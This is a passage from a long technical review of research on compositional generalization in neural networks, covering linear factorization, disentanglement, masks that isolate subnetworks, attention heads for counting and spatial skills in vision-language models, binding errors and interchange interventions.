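An R² of 1 means the sums are exact. Before calculating it, the researchers keep only the directions that the readouts use and rescale them so that one large direction can't dominate. In one toy example, a representation with no information about one of its two concepts had an R² of 0.991 before rescaling and 0.564 after. They also constructed representations that linear readouts could classify perfectly but whose R² was as low as 0.32.

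They measured orthogonality with the absolute cosine between directions, which is 0 for a right angle and 1 for parallel directions.

| | Pre-trained networks | Random baseline | Exact factorization with orthogonal concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.12 to 0.42 | 1 |
| Cosine between different concepts | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.32 | 0 |

The sums therefore account for about half of the variation that the readouts use. Each network's R² was above the baseline for its dataset but well below 1, and Uselis and colleagues describe the factorization as partial.

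The cosines correspond to angles of about 83 to 85 degrees, but near-right angles are easy to get in a large space. Directions chosen at random in 768 dimensions, a common size for these networks, would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. Training does seem to separate the concepts, and the better evidence for this is that a CLIP-style network with random weights had a higher cosine, 0.32.

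To test whether factorization is correlated with generalization, the researchers trained linear readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen ones. Networks with a higher R² had higher accuracy on all three datasets, and the network with random weights was near the bottom on both measures. The trend held when the readouts were trained on anywhere from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations. It flattened on dSprites and MPI3D, a dataset of photographed objects, when most networks were close to perfect accuracy.

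Some of this correlation is expected, because linear readouts need less training data when the representation is a sum. In earlier work on data diversity, Uselis and colleagues proved that two combinations per concept value can be enough if the factorization is exact. The combinations were new to the readouts, but the encoders may have seen many of them during pretraining. The results therefore describe how useful a finished representation is, not how well the encoder handles new combinations.

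### From the theorem to a benchmark score

You can't use the theorem to infer linear factorization from a high score on CLEVR or CLOSURE alone, because the score doesn't establish stability. Stability concerns the probabilities from many readouts, each trained on a different set, while the score measures only whether one network, trained on one set, answers correctly. To check stability, you'd have to train those readouts and compare them.

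The theorem also assumes that the encoder stays fixed while the readouts change. Developers usually train the encoder on the data too, so a different training set could move all the points as well as the boundaries. Uselis and colleagues list this as a limitation and regard exact stability as an idealization that real networks may only approximate.

The contrapositive of the theorem is that an encoder without exact factorization and orthogonality must fail transferability or stability for some valid training sets. This supports a version of the premise that networks without compositional structure would do worse. But these networks might fail only on training sets that the benchmark doesn't use, or fail only on stability, which doesn't affect accuracy.

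Because the theorem assumes a linear readout, it applies only to the last representation before the answer, and earlier ones could have any form. If several nonlinear layers follow the encoder, Uselis and colleagues treat all the layers before the final weighted sum as part of the encoder. A nonlinear readout could also classify held-out combinations correctly even if the representations were not linearly factorized.

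The theorem is also limited to naming each property of a picture. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their lists of concepts leave out spatial relations and binding (which property belongs to which object), and CLEVR questions depend on both. A plain sum of colour and shape vectors loses the binding, as in Smolensky's example.

A linearly factorized representation has reusable parts, but the network may not use separate sets of weights to compute them, so linear factorization doesn't establish structural compositionality.

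### Disentangled networks that fail to generalize

Earlier research had started with networks whose representations were already disentangled, meaning that each number corresponded to one property, such as size or horizontal position. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021), Montero, Ludwig and colleagues tested whether such representations help networks handle new combinations of properties.

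They used variational autoencoders, which compress a picture into a short list of numbers with an encoder and redraw it from that list with a decoder. Different training settings produced different degrees of disentanglement. The researchers then removed combinations from the training pictures and checked whether the networks could redraw them. With dSprites, they ran three kinds of test:

| What they removed from training | Result |
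|---|---|
| One of 243 combinations of shape, size, rotation and position | The networks redrew it |
| All squares in the right half of the picture | The networks failed |
| All shapes in the right half of the picture | The networks failed |

In the test with squares, the networks had seen squares on the left and other shapes on the right, but never squares on the right. The more disentangled networks tended to draw the most similar shape they had seen in that position, while the more entangled ones tended to draw a blob in the correct place. Greater disentanglement didn't improve generalization in any of the tests.

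Success with the single missing combination is weak evidence of composition, because the networks had trained on many nearly identical pictures and could have interpolated between them. A benchmark that holds out only a few combinations has the same weakness.

The most informative experiment removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true properties directly. The decoder still failed to draw squares on the right, even though its input was a perfect linear factorization, with a separate coordinate for each property. A linear readout could have identified "square" and "right" from that input.

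This doesn't contradict the theorem of Uselis and colleagues, which guarantees success only for linear readouts. Drawing a picture is a nonlinear task, and the decoder had learned to draw a square only at the positions where it had seen one. So a network with compositional representations can still use them in a way that doesn't generalize.

The failure can also come from the encoder. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues distinguished between an encoder that puts a new combination in the wrong place and a decoder that fails to draw it from the right place. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) removed the need for drawing by using classifiers instead. It found that classifiers working from disentangled representations did essentially no better than chance on new combinations in dSprites and MPI3D, though some reached nearly 30% on 3D Shapes after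 adjustment for chance.

One possible reason is the problem with the blue ball at (−1, −1). On the three training objects, the first coordinate stands for colour and the second for shape, so the representation looks perfectly disentangled. You would find the problem only by checking where the encoder puts the fourth object, the blue ball.

These findings may depend on the type of network. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) objects that the early negative results came only from variational autoencoders that represent each property with a single number, and asks whether other designs could combine disentanglement with generalization. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) notes that disentanglement has helped in specific settings, but *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relationship between disentanglement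 and generalization as unclear.

### Decodable parts in networks that succeed

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, instead looked for structure in ordinary networks that had learned to generalize. Their artificial tasks have known parts. Each task combines up to K of M modules, which here are tables of weights Θ that the researchers created to define the task. The strength z of each chosen module ranges from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For an input x, the correct output is:

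y = Ω · ReLU(z₁Θ₁x + z₂Θ₂x + …)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a final table of weights that all tasks share. With 16 modules, 120,960 tasks use exactly three of them. A monolithic network receives x and a description of the task, trains on some tasks and has to perform the others.

Larger networks and more training tasks improved accuracy on the held-out tasks, as long as training covered the modules well enough. Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can approximate all the tasks with a number of neurons that grows in proportion to the number of modules. Memorising every task would require far more neurons, so this network has the same advantage over memorisation that the colour and shape detectors have over a lookup table. The proof shows that such a network exists but doesn't show that training will produce it.

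To see whether the networks represented the parts, the researchers trained a linear readout to recover the module strengths from a hidden layer's activity and tested it on held-out tasks. They repeated this with several ways of describing the task. The table gives R² values, and a negative R² means the readout did worse than always predicting the average.

| Description of the task | Strengths read from the description | Strengths read from hidden activity | Accuracy on held-out tasks |
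|---|---|---|---|
| The strengths themselves | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| A written instruction | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Strengths scrambled by another network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Examples of inputs and outputs | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The last two rows are the most interesting. A linear readout couldn't recover the strengths well from the description itself, so the network had to convert the description into a form that made them easy to read.

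Networks that generalized less well also had less readable strengths. Across networks of different sizes, readability accounted for 84% to 93% of the variation in accuracy on held-out tasks, depending on how the researchers described the task. In networks that failed to generalize, the deeper layers lost information about the strengths even when the network received them directly. This agrees with Montero and colleagues' finding that a disentangled input isn't enough for generalization.

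Redhardt and colleagues also proved that if a network performs well enough on most tasks, some decoder must be able to recover the parts. For example, if a network is right more than 99% of the time, and any two tasks give the same output on fewer than 80% of inputs, a decoder can identify the task with at least 90% probability. But that decoder can be any function of the task description, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the parts are linearly readable from the network's hidden activity, although they were in the researchers' experiments.

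The relationship was looser in four text-to-image models. Redhardt and colleagues gave them prompts such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt" and used a vision-language model to judge the pictures. They also trained linear readouts to identify the animal, food and clothing from the models' activity. Pictures were more successful for the types of prompt whose parts were easier to read from the activity, and this readability accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success, depending on the model. Some of this could reflect the difficulty of the concepts, since an unusual object may be harder both to read from the activity and to draw.

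## Whether separate parts of a network carry out separate subtasks

A linear readout can show that a network's activity encodes an object's colour, but not which weights compute the colour or what else those weights do. Structural compositionality requires a separate part for each subroutine, so it depends on what the weights do. Researchers have looked for such parts in small networks trained on artificial puzzles and, more recently, in vision-language models.

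### Isolating the weights for one condition

In Lepori and colleagues' puzzles, the network must find the one image in four that breaks a rule. Each rule combines two of three conditions: one shape is inside another ("inside"), the shapes touch ("contact"), and the image has the right number of shapes for that puzzle ("number"). Under the rule "inside and contact", the odd image can break either condition or both. The network turns each image into a vector and picks the image whose vector is least similar to the others.

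Once a network had learned a rule, Lepori and colleagues froze its weights and looked for a small set of them that could judge "inside" alone. They gave every weight a switch, set to 1 to keep the weight or 0 to remove it, and trained only the switches to minimise:

loss on "inside" puzzles + λ × number of weights kept

In these puzzles, the odd image is the one in which no shape is inside another, whether or not the shapes touch. Training makes small adjustments, which a two-position switch doesn't allow, so each switch starts as a value between 0 and 1. A formula pushes that value towards 0 or 1 as training continues, and the finished set of switches is called a mask.

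The mask divides the network in two. Lepori and colleagues tested the weights it kept, and then tested the original network without those weights. Both versions got puzzles in which the odd image broke only "inside" and puzzles in which it broke only "contact". These made-up accuracies show what to expect, where guessing would get 25%:

| | "Inside" puzzles | "Contact" puzzles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
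| Composing network, kept weights | 95% | 30% | +65 |
| Composing network, remaining weights | 30% | 90% | −60 |
| Template network, kept weights | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Template network, remaining weights | 40% | 40% | 0 |

In the template network, whatever the mask keeps or removes should affect both kinds of puzzle equally.

### Which conditions came apart

The kept weights alone turned out to be weak evidence. Choosing which of about 20 million weights to keep is a kind of training, so a mask can create an ability the network never had. To check for this, Lepori and colleagues learned masks for untrained networks with random weights. They used ResNet50, a convolutional network, which uses the same weights to search for visual patterns at every position in a picture. Even in the random networks, the kept weights did better on the chosen condition than on the other one. This advantage did not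 differ significantly between trained and random networks for any of the conditions.

Testing the weights outside the mask is more informative. After the researchers removed the mask's weights from a random ResNet50, the rest of the network scored at chance on both kinds of puzzle. If the rest of a trained network still does well on one kind, training must have at least partly separated the two conditions.

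The table shows whether removing the weights for a condition hurt performance on that condition significantly more than on the other one. Wide ResNet50 is a version of ResNet50 with more weights in each layer.

| Rule | Condition removed | ResNet50 | ResNet50 differs from random networks | Wide ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside and contact | Inside | No | No | No |
| | Contact | No | No | Yes (p < 0.05) |
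| Inside and number | Inside | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.001) | No |
| | Number | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.001) | No |
| Number and contact | Contact | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| | Number | No | No | No |

ResNet50 separated both conditions for one rule, one condition for a second rule, and neither for "inside and contact". Lepori and colleagues trained only three networks of each type per rule, so "no" in the table means they didn't find a clear difference, though one may exist.

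All these networks solved at least 99.4% of their puzzles, except one ResNet50 that reached only 75.9% on "inside and contact". Accuracy did not indicate which conditions a network would separate.

The results for "number" are puzzling, because ResNet50 separated it from "inside" but not from "contact". Lepori and colleagues suggest that in the second case the network handles "contact" in a small, separate set of weights and spreads "number" more widely. But the masks for "contact" kept between 1.0 and 8.2 million weights, while those for "number" kept only 0.2 to 1.8 million. The network may instead have had several sets of weights that could each judge the number of shapes, so removing one set made little difference.

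A ResNet50 trained on "inside and number" provides some support for the view that separate parts of a network carry out separate subtasks. Lepori and colleagues learned three masks for each condition and divided the number of weights that all three kept by the number that at least one kept. This overlap was 96% or more in every layer for "inside", but only 13% to 52% for "number", so quite different sets of weights could carry out "number". The overlap between the two conditions was even lower, at 3% to 12% in most layers. However, that comparison used only the weights that all three masks for a condition kept, and the "number" masks shared so few that a low overlap was likely.

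Lepori and colleagues also chose their masks in a way that favoured separation. For each network and condition, they tried 24 combinations of settings. Among those whose kept weights scored at least 90% on their own task, they picked the one with the largest difference after removing those weights. They used separate validation examples to choose, which guards against picking a lucky result, but the results still describe the most separable division they could find rather than a typical one. For the random networks, they reused the settings chosen for the trained networks. A stricter control would run the same search on the random networks.

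Lepori and colleagues first trained some ResNet50s to recognise altered copies of the same picture, but this pretraining made no clear difference to how separable the networks were. In a small language transformer that judged grammatical agreement, pretraining did make the separation into parts more consistent.

They also tried a vision transformer but excluded it because it never passed 90% accuracy on any rule. Across 16 combinations of settings, its best scores were 86% on "number and contact", 54% on "inside and number" and 46% on "inside and contact". The visual evidence therefore comes entirely from convolutional networks, whereas LXMERT and its successors process their input with transformers.

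The puzzles are also simpler than most CLEVR questions because a network can check "inside" and "contact" in parallel and then combine the results. To count the metal spheres in a CLEVR image, it has to find them first. So separate weights for the two checks don't show that a network can pass the result of one step to the next.

### Separate parts without reuse

Answering the CLEVR question about large things and metal spheres requires counting twice. A programmer would write one counting function and call it both times, but a network could learn two separate counters. It would then have separable parts, yet improving one counter wouldn't improve the other.

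Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested for this with masks before Lepori and colleagues adapted the method. They trained a network to take four two-digit numbers and compute a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. After training, they learned a mask for a + b alone. These are the accuracies for a standard feedforward network:

| | a + b | c + d |
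|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 100% | 100% |
| Weights kept for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| Remaining weights | 20% | 94% |

The network had learned addition twice, in largely different weights. The separation was even clearer in a recurrent network, which processes its input over several time steps. With only the remaining weights, that network scored 2% on a + b and 100% on c + d. The results were much the same when the researchers gave it one pair at a time, so that it could have used the same adder for both.

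In another experiment, a network had to add or multiply the same two numbers, depending on an instruction. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the operations are alike. They suspect that reuse is hard to learn because the network would have to bring different pairs of numbers to one adder in the same form, but the weights that move the numbers also transform them.

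A network that doesn't reuse its parts can do worse on combinations held out of training. Yamada and colleagues found that networks did much better on CLOSURE when the same weights handled a given operation wherever it came in the program. If a network has a separate counter for each position in the program, a new kind of question may require counting at a position where training never produced a counter.

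Csordás and colleagues also found weights for specific combinations in networks that translate SCAN's commands into actions. They trained each network on all kinds of commands, including "jump twice". Then they learned a mask using a restricted set in which "jump" appears only by itself, while other verbs appear with "twice". A network with a general rule for "twice" should need no extra weights for "jump twice". But the masked networks did much worse on the missing combinations, so the masks must have removed weights that those combinations relied on. In the recurrent network's last layer, the mask removed almost half of the weights for the jump action. The full networks could perform the task, so they had learned the combinations without relying only on reusable rules.

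Lepori and colleagues, who looked for parts that do one job, reply that this experiment didn't look for such subroutines, for example a part that repeats an action. The two findings are compatible, because Csordás and colleagues measured what a network needs beyond its general rules. A network could have a part for "twice" and also extra weights for particular commands.

Networks that classify photographs had specialised weights too. Csordás and colleagues learned masks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, leaving out one class at a time. Accuracy dropped sharply on the missing class and only slightly on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. So weights can specialise in a kind of answer as well as in a step of reasoning, and in either case, removing them would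 damage one ability more than another.

### Attention heads that matter for counting

Vision-language models have billions of weights, so researchers usually study larger units, such as attention heads. *Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) looked for the heads that help Qwen2.5-VL-7B count. This open model has 784 heads. When shown up to ten black dots on a white background, it counts them correctly 76% of the time.

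They made pairs of pictures with the same layout but different numbers of dots, such as three and five. They then applied activation patching to one head at a time and measured how far each patch shifted the answer from "three" towards "five". Only 43 heads, or 5.5%, had an effect above the threshold they set.

To find out what particular heads contribute, Che and colleagues translated each head's output into the words in the model's vocabulary that it most resembles. They describe roughly three stages:

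- Heads in the earliest layers, mostly layer 1, look at the objects and pick up colours and shapes.
- Heads in layers 18 to 24 look at the objects and produce output that resembles number words. For three dots, the closest match to one head's output was the Chinese character for "three".
- Heads in the last layers mostly ignore the picture and gather number information that earlier layers have already produced.

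The apparent steps in this procedure all belong to counting, so they don't show whether counting is separate from other abilities. To test this, Che and colleagues replaced each head's activity with its average and listed the 20 most important heads for each of several tasks. Counting shared few of these heads with naming colours, but more than a third with tasks that need more reasoning.

Attention heads shared between tasks can be evidence for or against composition. If a question about spatial relations also requires counting, a compositional network should answer it using the same heads it uses to count in other tasks. But if those heads also compare objects' positions, counting and comparing aren't separate subroutines. Telling these cases apart requires tasks that each use only one subroutine.

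Che and colleagues also found that further training on counting dots and polygons raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores on three general benchmarks by an average of 1.54 points. They attribute the gain to the shared heads. However, the training changed attention weights in every layer, so it could have come from other heads.

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, studied eight abilities at once, including object recognition, mathematical reasoning and decision-making. GPT-4.1 broke 1,409 questions into steps and labelled each step with one of these abilities, and people checked the results. The researchers then trained a probe on each attention head to predict which ability a step required.

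Fewer than 7% of the heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B predicted an ability with more than 90% accuracy. About 18% of the heads linked to an ability were linked to more than one. Picking a random 10% of heads for each of the eight abilities would link about 33% of the chosen heads to more than one. If the researchers used their usual cut-off of the top 10%, the overlap is therefore lower than chance, which suggests some specialisation.

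To test whether each ability depends on these heads, Jiang and colleagues suppressed the top 10% for each one. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy on mathematical steps fell to zero when they suppressed the mathematics heads, compared with 66% when they suppressed the same number of random heads. They then repeated the test on 200 questions from each of two existing benchmarks. On CLEVR-Math, which adds arithmetic to CLEVR's scenes, they suppressed the mathematics heads, and on OK-VQA they suppressed the heads for recognising objects and scenes.

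| Model | CLEVR-Math, before → after | OK-VQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 94% → 0% | 54% → 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70% → 59% | 55% → 55% |
| InternVL3-2B | 20% → 29% | 46% → 44% |
| InternVL3-8B | 93% → 13% | 51% → 53% |
| Gemma 3n, smaller version | 14% → 14% | 21% → 18% |
| Gemma 3n, larger version | 14% → 13% | 20% → 21% |

Jiang and colleagues describe this as a significant drop in all the models, but only two models lost most of their accuracy on either benchmark, and some scores rose. The score of 0% is suspicious because the answers on CLEVR-Math are mostly small numbers, so a model that had lost only its arithmetic should still get a few right by luck. Jiang and colleagues report that the errors were mainly arithmetical and that visual abilities were largely intact, but without a random-head comparison for these benchmarks, it's hard to rule out more general damage.

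They also had to name the eight abilities before looking for them. If a model divides its work in some other way, heads whose functions partly overlap with "inference" or "decision-making" could still pass the test. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same limitation: they can learn a mask for "inside" only after deciding that "inside" might be a subroutine.

### Measuring separation between skills

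Li and Li (2026), in *Uncovering Separable and Composable Skill Mechanisms in Vision-Language Models*, looked for attention heads that affect one skill more than others, since a head that is important for counting can be just as important for everything else. Their method, DISCO, covers four skills: counting objects, judging their position, comparing sizes and comparing distances.

For each question, Li and Li edited the picture so that the correct answer changed, for example from three people to four. They used activation patching to measure how far each head shifted the model towards the new answer. A head's raw score for a skill is its average shift multiplied by the share of questions on which the shift went in the right direction. They put these scores on a common scale to compare skills.

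A head h joins the set for skill k if its score R passes a minimum and also meets this condition:

R(h, k) ≥ λ × (highest score of h on any other skill)

Suppose a head scores 2.0 for counting, 0.8 for position and less for the other two. With λ = 2 it needs at least 1.6, so it joins the counting set. With λ = 3 it would need 2.4 and stays out. Li and Li tried values of λ from 0 to 5 and chose the one that gave each skill the highest separability:

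separability = effect on the skill itself − largest effect on any other skill

The effect is the percentage of answers that change when the researchers disrupt the set, minus the percentage that change when they disrupt a similar set of random heads. If disrupting the counting heads has an effect of 45 points on counting and at most 16 on any other skill, separability is 29. The researchers disrupted heads in two ways, by copying in activity from the edited picture and by erasing or reversing the heads' output, and averaged the results. They tested the chosen heads on new questions:

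| Separability, in points | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 41.95 | 54.03 | 25.36 |
| Position | 23.99 | 8.80 | 9.69 |
| Size | 20.05 | 24.91 | 26.10 |
| Distance | 27.61 | 42.58 | 18.98 |
| Average | 28.40 | 32.58 | 20.03 |

All the averages are positive, so each model has heads that matter more for one skill than for the others. Counting stands out most in two of the three models. The result for position is less clear. In Qwen3-VL and Gemma, erasing the position heads affected some other skill more than position, and the average was positive only because of the results from copying activity.

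Selecting heads by importance alone doesn't separate the skills. When Li and Li took the 20 highest-scoring heads for each skill in Qwen2.5-VL, average separability was −4.69. Removing heads that appeared on more than one list raised it to 8.40. A list of important heads, such as Che and colleagues' list for counting, is therefore weak evidence about whether a skill has its own part of the network.

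### Combining the skills

Li and Li then used questions that need two skills, such as finding which objects are on the left and counting them. If the heads for skills A and B both contribute, disrupting both sets should do more damage than disrupting one:

composability = damage(A and B) − the larger of damage(A and random heads) and damage(B and random heads)

Damage here is the percentage of correct answers that become wrong. The random heads keep the total number of disrupted heads the same. The table also gives separability, which for these questions is the effect of erasing the heads for the two required skills minus the effect of erasing those for the other two.

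| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composability: position and size | 12.82 | 13.65 | 2.42 |
| Composability: counting and position | 8.28 | 2.30 | −1.53 |
| Composability: distance and size | −2.12 | 8.47 | 8.92 |
| Average composability | 6.33 | 8.14 | 3.27 |
| Separability: position and size | 28.97 | 32.70 | 14.81 |
| Separability: counting and position | 29.26 | 35.10 | 5.37 |
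| Separability: distance and size | −7.62 | −2.52 | −0.31 |

Average composability is small but positive in every model, and two of the nine results are negative. In those two cases, disrupting both sets of relevant heads did less damage than disrupting one set and some random heads.

The results for questions that combine distance and size are the hardest to reconcile with separate, reusable skills. In all three models, erasing the heads for distance and size affected these questions less than erasing the heads for counting and position, skills the questions supposedly don't need. When the models have to combine distance and size, they may use different heads from the ones Li and Li found with single-skill questions.

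Composability is also an awkward measure of composition because it depends on how badly each disruption damages a skill. Suppose a question needs two steps, and disrupting the heads for either step always makes the answer wrong. Disrupting both can't do any more damage, so composability is zero even though the network works in steps. If the two disruptions instead cause independent failures on 40% and 30% of questions, together they cause failures on 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58%. Ignoring the effect of random heads, composability is then 58 − 40 = 18 points. A low score could therefore mean that the skills don't combine, or that disrupting one set of heads is enough to make the answer wrong. A high score shows that both sets contribute, but not that one passes its result to the other.

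### Heads for a skill or for a kind of answer

Some heads may help a model write a particular answer rather than work it out. If a head helps produce the letter B, disrupting it will lower accuracy on all questions with the answer B, and a researcher who tests only counting questions could mistake it for a counting head. Li and Li measured this problem in Qwen2.5-VL by selecting heads with one answer format and testing them with another. The numbers are average separability across the four skills.

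| Format used to select heads | Tested with written answers ("4 people") | Tested with letters ("B") | Tested with true or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 40.06 | 6.67 | 8.10 |
| Letters | 11.10 | 18.49 | 8.55 |
| Both | 32.53 | 14.91 | 10.78 |

When the questions and skills stayed the same but the answers changed from words to letters, separability fell from 40.06 to 6.67. Much of the apparent separation between skills must therefore have come from heads tied to the form of the answer. Selecting heads using both formats helped, but separability was still only 10.78 on true-or-false questions, which the selection hadn't included. Changing the style of the pictures from photographs to cartoons or oil paintings made little difference.

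The same problem could affect the other studies of heads. Che and colleagues always asked for a number, so some of their 43 heads, especially the late ones that produce number words, may help with writing numbers in general. Jiang and colleagues measured each head's activity on the words of the model's answer. Steps labelled as mathematics often end in a number, so a head that responds to numbers could look like a head for mathematical reasoning. Both groups could check this by asking for the same results in other forms, such as a yes-or-no answer to "are there three dots?"

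Li and Li also raise this objection against work on whole layers. *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) assigns each visual skill to the layer where replacing activity has the largest effect. According to Li and Li, it located counting with questions answered by numbers and recognition with yes-or-no questions, so the layers could differ because the types of answer differ. When they applied its approach to their own four skills, average separability was slightly below zero in all three models. Their own method, DISCO, had an advantage in this comparison because they designed it to maximise separability. Even so, each layer in these models contains many heads, and disrupting a whole layer would damage several skills at once if it contained the heads for those skills.

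## Whether intermediate results can be traced and changed inside a network

Masks and skill-specific heads can show which parts of a network matter for finding or counting, but not what those parts pass on to the next step. A network that answers "what colour is the ball?" in steps first works out which object is the ball and then looks up that object's colour. Its activity must at some point hold the result of the first step in a form that the second step uses. If a researcher changes that result to pick out the cube, the network should answer with the cube's colour.

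### Why binding is the hard case

Suppose a network detects red, blue, a cube and a ball in a picture of a red cube and a blue ball. It would detect the same four things in a picture of a blue cube and a red ball. These detections are enough to answer "is there a cube?" but not "what colour is the cube?", which requires binding each colour to its shape. Adding up one vector per concept loses this binding, as in Smolensky's example. If n objects all have different colours and shapes, there are n! ways to pair the colours with the shapes, which is 2 for two objects, 120 for five and about 3.6 million for ten.

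A separate detector for every combination, such as "red cube", would avoid the problem but generalize as badly as the lookup table. A network with shared detectors for colours and shapes needs some way to track which colour belongs to which object. People do this by attending to objects one at a time. When they have to answer quickly, they sometimes report a red square in a picture of a green square and a red circle.

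In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) looked for similar mistakes in GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. In one task, the models had to say whether a picture contained a green circle among up to 50 red circles. They were always right, however many red circles there were. In another, they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so neither colour nor shape alone identified the target. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew. The number of objects can't be the only cause of this drop, since it made no difference in the first task.

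The models also had to describe scenes of 8 to 15 objects. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, for example, could lead a model to report a yellow X that isn't there. The more such triplets a scene contained, the more mistakes the models made.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models have compositional representations, because a system with a separate detector for every combination would have no separate features to mix up. This argument is unusual because it infers structure from errors instead of accuracy. But it assumes that the detectors for combinations work perfectly. An imperfect "green L" detector might also respond to a green T because the two look alike, and would then make more mistakes in exactly these scenes.

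Their last experiment reduced the opportunity for binding errors by splitting a picture into parts. The models had to choose which of two pairs of objects showed the same relations as a third pair, such as same shape but different colour. When each pair had its own picture, GPT-4v's accuracy rose from 91% to 99%. Gemini's went from 56% to 60%, which is within the margin of error and not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Yet Gemini listed all the objects' features correctly even when the pairs shared one picture, so binding errors can't fully explain its poor score.

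These experiments changed the pictures but not the models' internal activity, which the companies don't make available. Testing whether a model holds and uses an intermediate result requires an open model. All four models also now have successors.

### Early evidence from attention patterns

Before researchers began swapping intermediate results in these networks, some looked for signs of reasoning steps in the networks' attention. In *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*, Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues (2021) trained two small versions of LXMERT on GQA. One used an ordinary object detector, and the other received the correct list of objects from GQA's annotations.

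For each attention head, the researchers counted how many words or objects together received 90% of the attention. With 36 objects, the count is 1 for a head that puts all its attention on one object and 33 for a head that spreads it evenly. In the network with perfect vision, some heads switched between these two extremes depending on the question. When a question involved choosing a colour, three of the four heads in one layer focused sharply and the fourth spread its attention. In the network with ordinary vision, attention depended much less on the type of question.

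Kervadec and colleagues then made some of the heads in the network with perfect vision attend evenly to everything, which removes their ability to select:

| Heads forced to attend evenly | Accuracy on GQA |
|---|---|
| None | 91.5% |
| Objects attending to objects | 91.4% |
| Objects attending to words | 68.1% |
| Words attending to objects | 52.8% |
| Words attending to words | 37.9% |

They conclude that most of the reasoning happens in the word vectors, which gather information from the picture. They also describe the network as resilient to losing the heads through which objects attend to words, but its score fell by 23 points without them.

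The main limitation, which they acknowledge, is that such a count measures how widely a head spreads its attention but doesn't identify what it attends to. The count would be the same if a head focused equally sharply on the fork in one picture and the bowl in another.

They also initialized a network with ordinary vision using the weights of the one with perfect vision. Accuracy on questions with rare answers rose from 42.9% to 48.5%. When both networks also had LXMERT's usual pre-training, the gain was only 0.8 points. The network with perfect vision had evidently learned something useful, but the gain doesn't show that it had learned a sequence of steps.

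### Swapping one variable between two pictures

Causal abstraction is a more direct test. Researchers propose a program, match its variables to parts of the network's activity, and check whether changing one of those parts has the same effect as changing the matching variable in the program.

A network might answer the question "how many cubes and balls are there in total?" by counting the cubes, counting the balls and adding the two numbers. Suppose the first picture has 3 cubes and 2 balls, and the second has 1 cube and 6 balls, so the correct answers are 5 and 7. To test whether a particular activity holds the number of cubes, a researcher can copy it from the run on the second picture into the run on the first, and let the network finish. If the activity does hold that number and the network uses this program, it should add 1 cube and 2 balls and answer 3.

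| What the copied activity holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The number of cubes | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| The number of balls | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| The final answer | 7 |
| Nothing that the answer depends on | 5 |

An answer of 3 would be wrong for both pictures, so the network can't have got it by copying a finished answer. A single match could still be a coincidence, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of pictures. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network gives the predicted answer.

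This is a form of activation patching, but the program predicts each answer in advance. It also allows for variables that don't have a unit of their own. Suppose one unit holds cubes plus balls and another holds cubes minus balls. Their activity is (5, 1) for the first picture and (7, −5) for the second, and the network reads its answer from the first unit. Copying the first unit alone gives an answer of 7, and copying the second alone gives 5. To swap only the number of cubes, you first have to convert the activity:

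cubes = (first + second) / 2

balls = (first − second) / 2

You then combine the 1 cube from the second picture with the 2 balls from the first. Converting back gives (3, −1), and the network now outputs 3.

The conversion is called an alignment map. Researchers don't know the right map for a real network beforehand, so they often learn one with a method called distributed alignment search. The method rotates the activity, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, rotates back, and adjusts the rotation until the network's answers match the program's predictions as often as possible. Researchers then measure the match on input pairs they didn't use to find the rotation.

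### Objects first, then relations

*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to vision transformers, which Lepori's earlier study with masks had to exclude because their accuracy was too low. In the easier of two tasks, the network had to determine whether two objects had the same shape and colour. In the harder one, it was given two pairs of objects and had to determine whether both pairs showed the same relation, meaning that both matched or neither did. After further training on these tasks, networks pre-trained with the CLIP and DINOv2 methods classified at least 97% of new pictures correctly.

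An obvious program for the easier task finds each object's shape and colour and then compares them. If a network runs this program on two objects that differ only in colour, replacing its representation of one object's colour with one from another picture that matches the other object's colour should change the answer from "different" to "same". Lepori and colleagues could swap colour or shape in this way in the early layers without disturbing the other property. Each object's properties were in the vectors for its own part of the picture, so location could link a colour to a shape.

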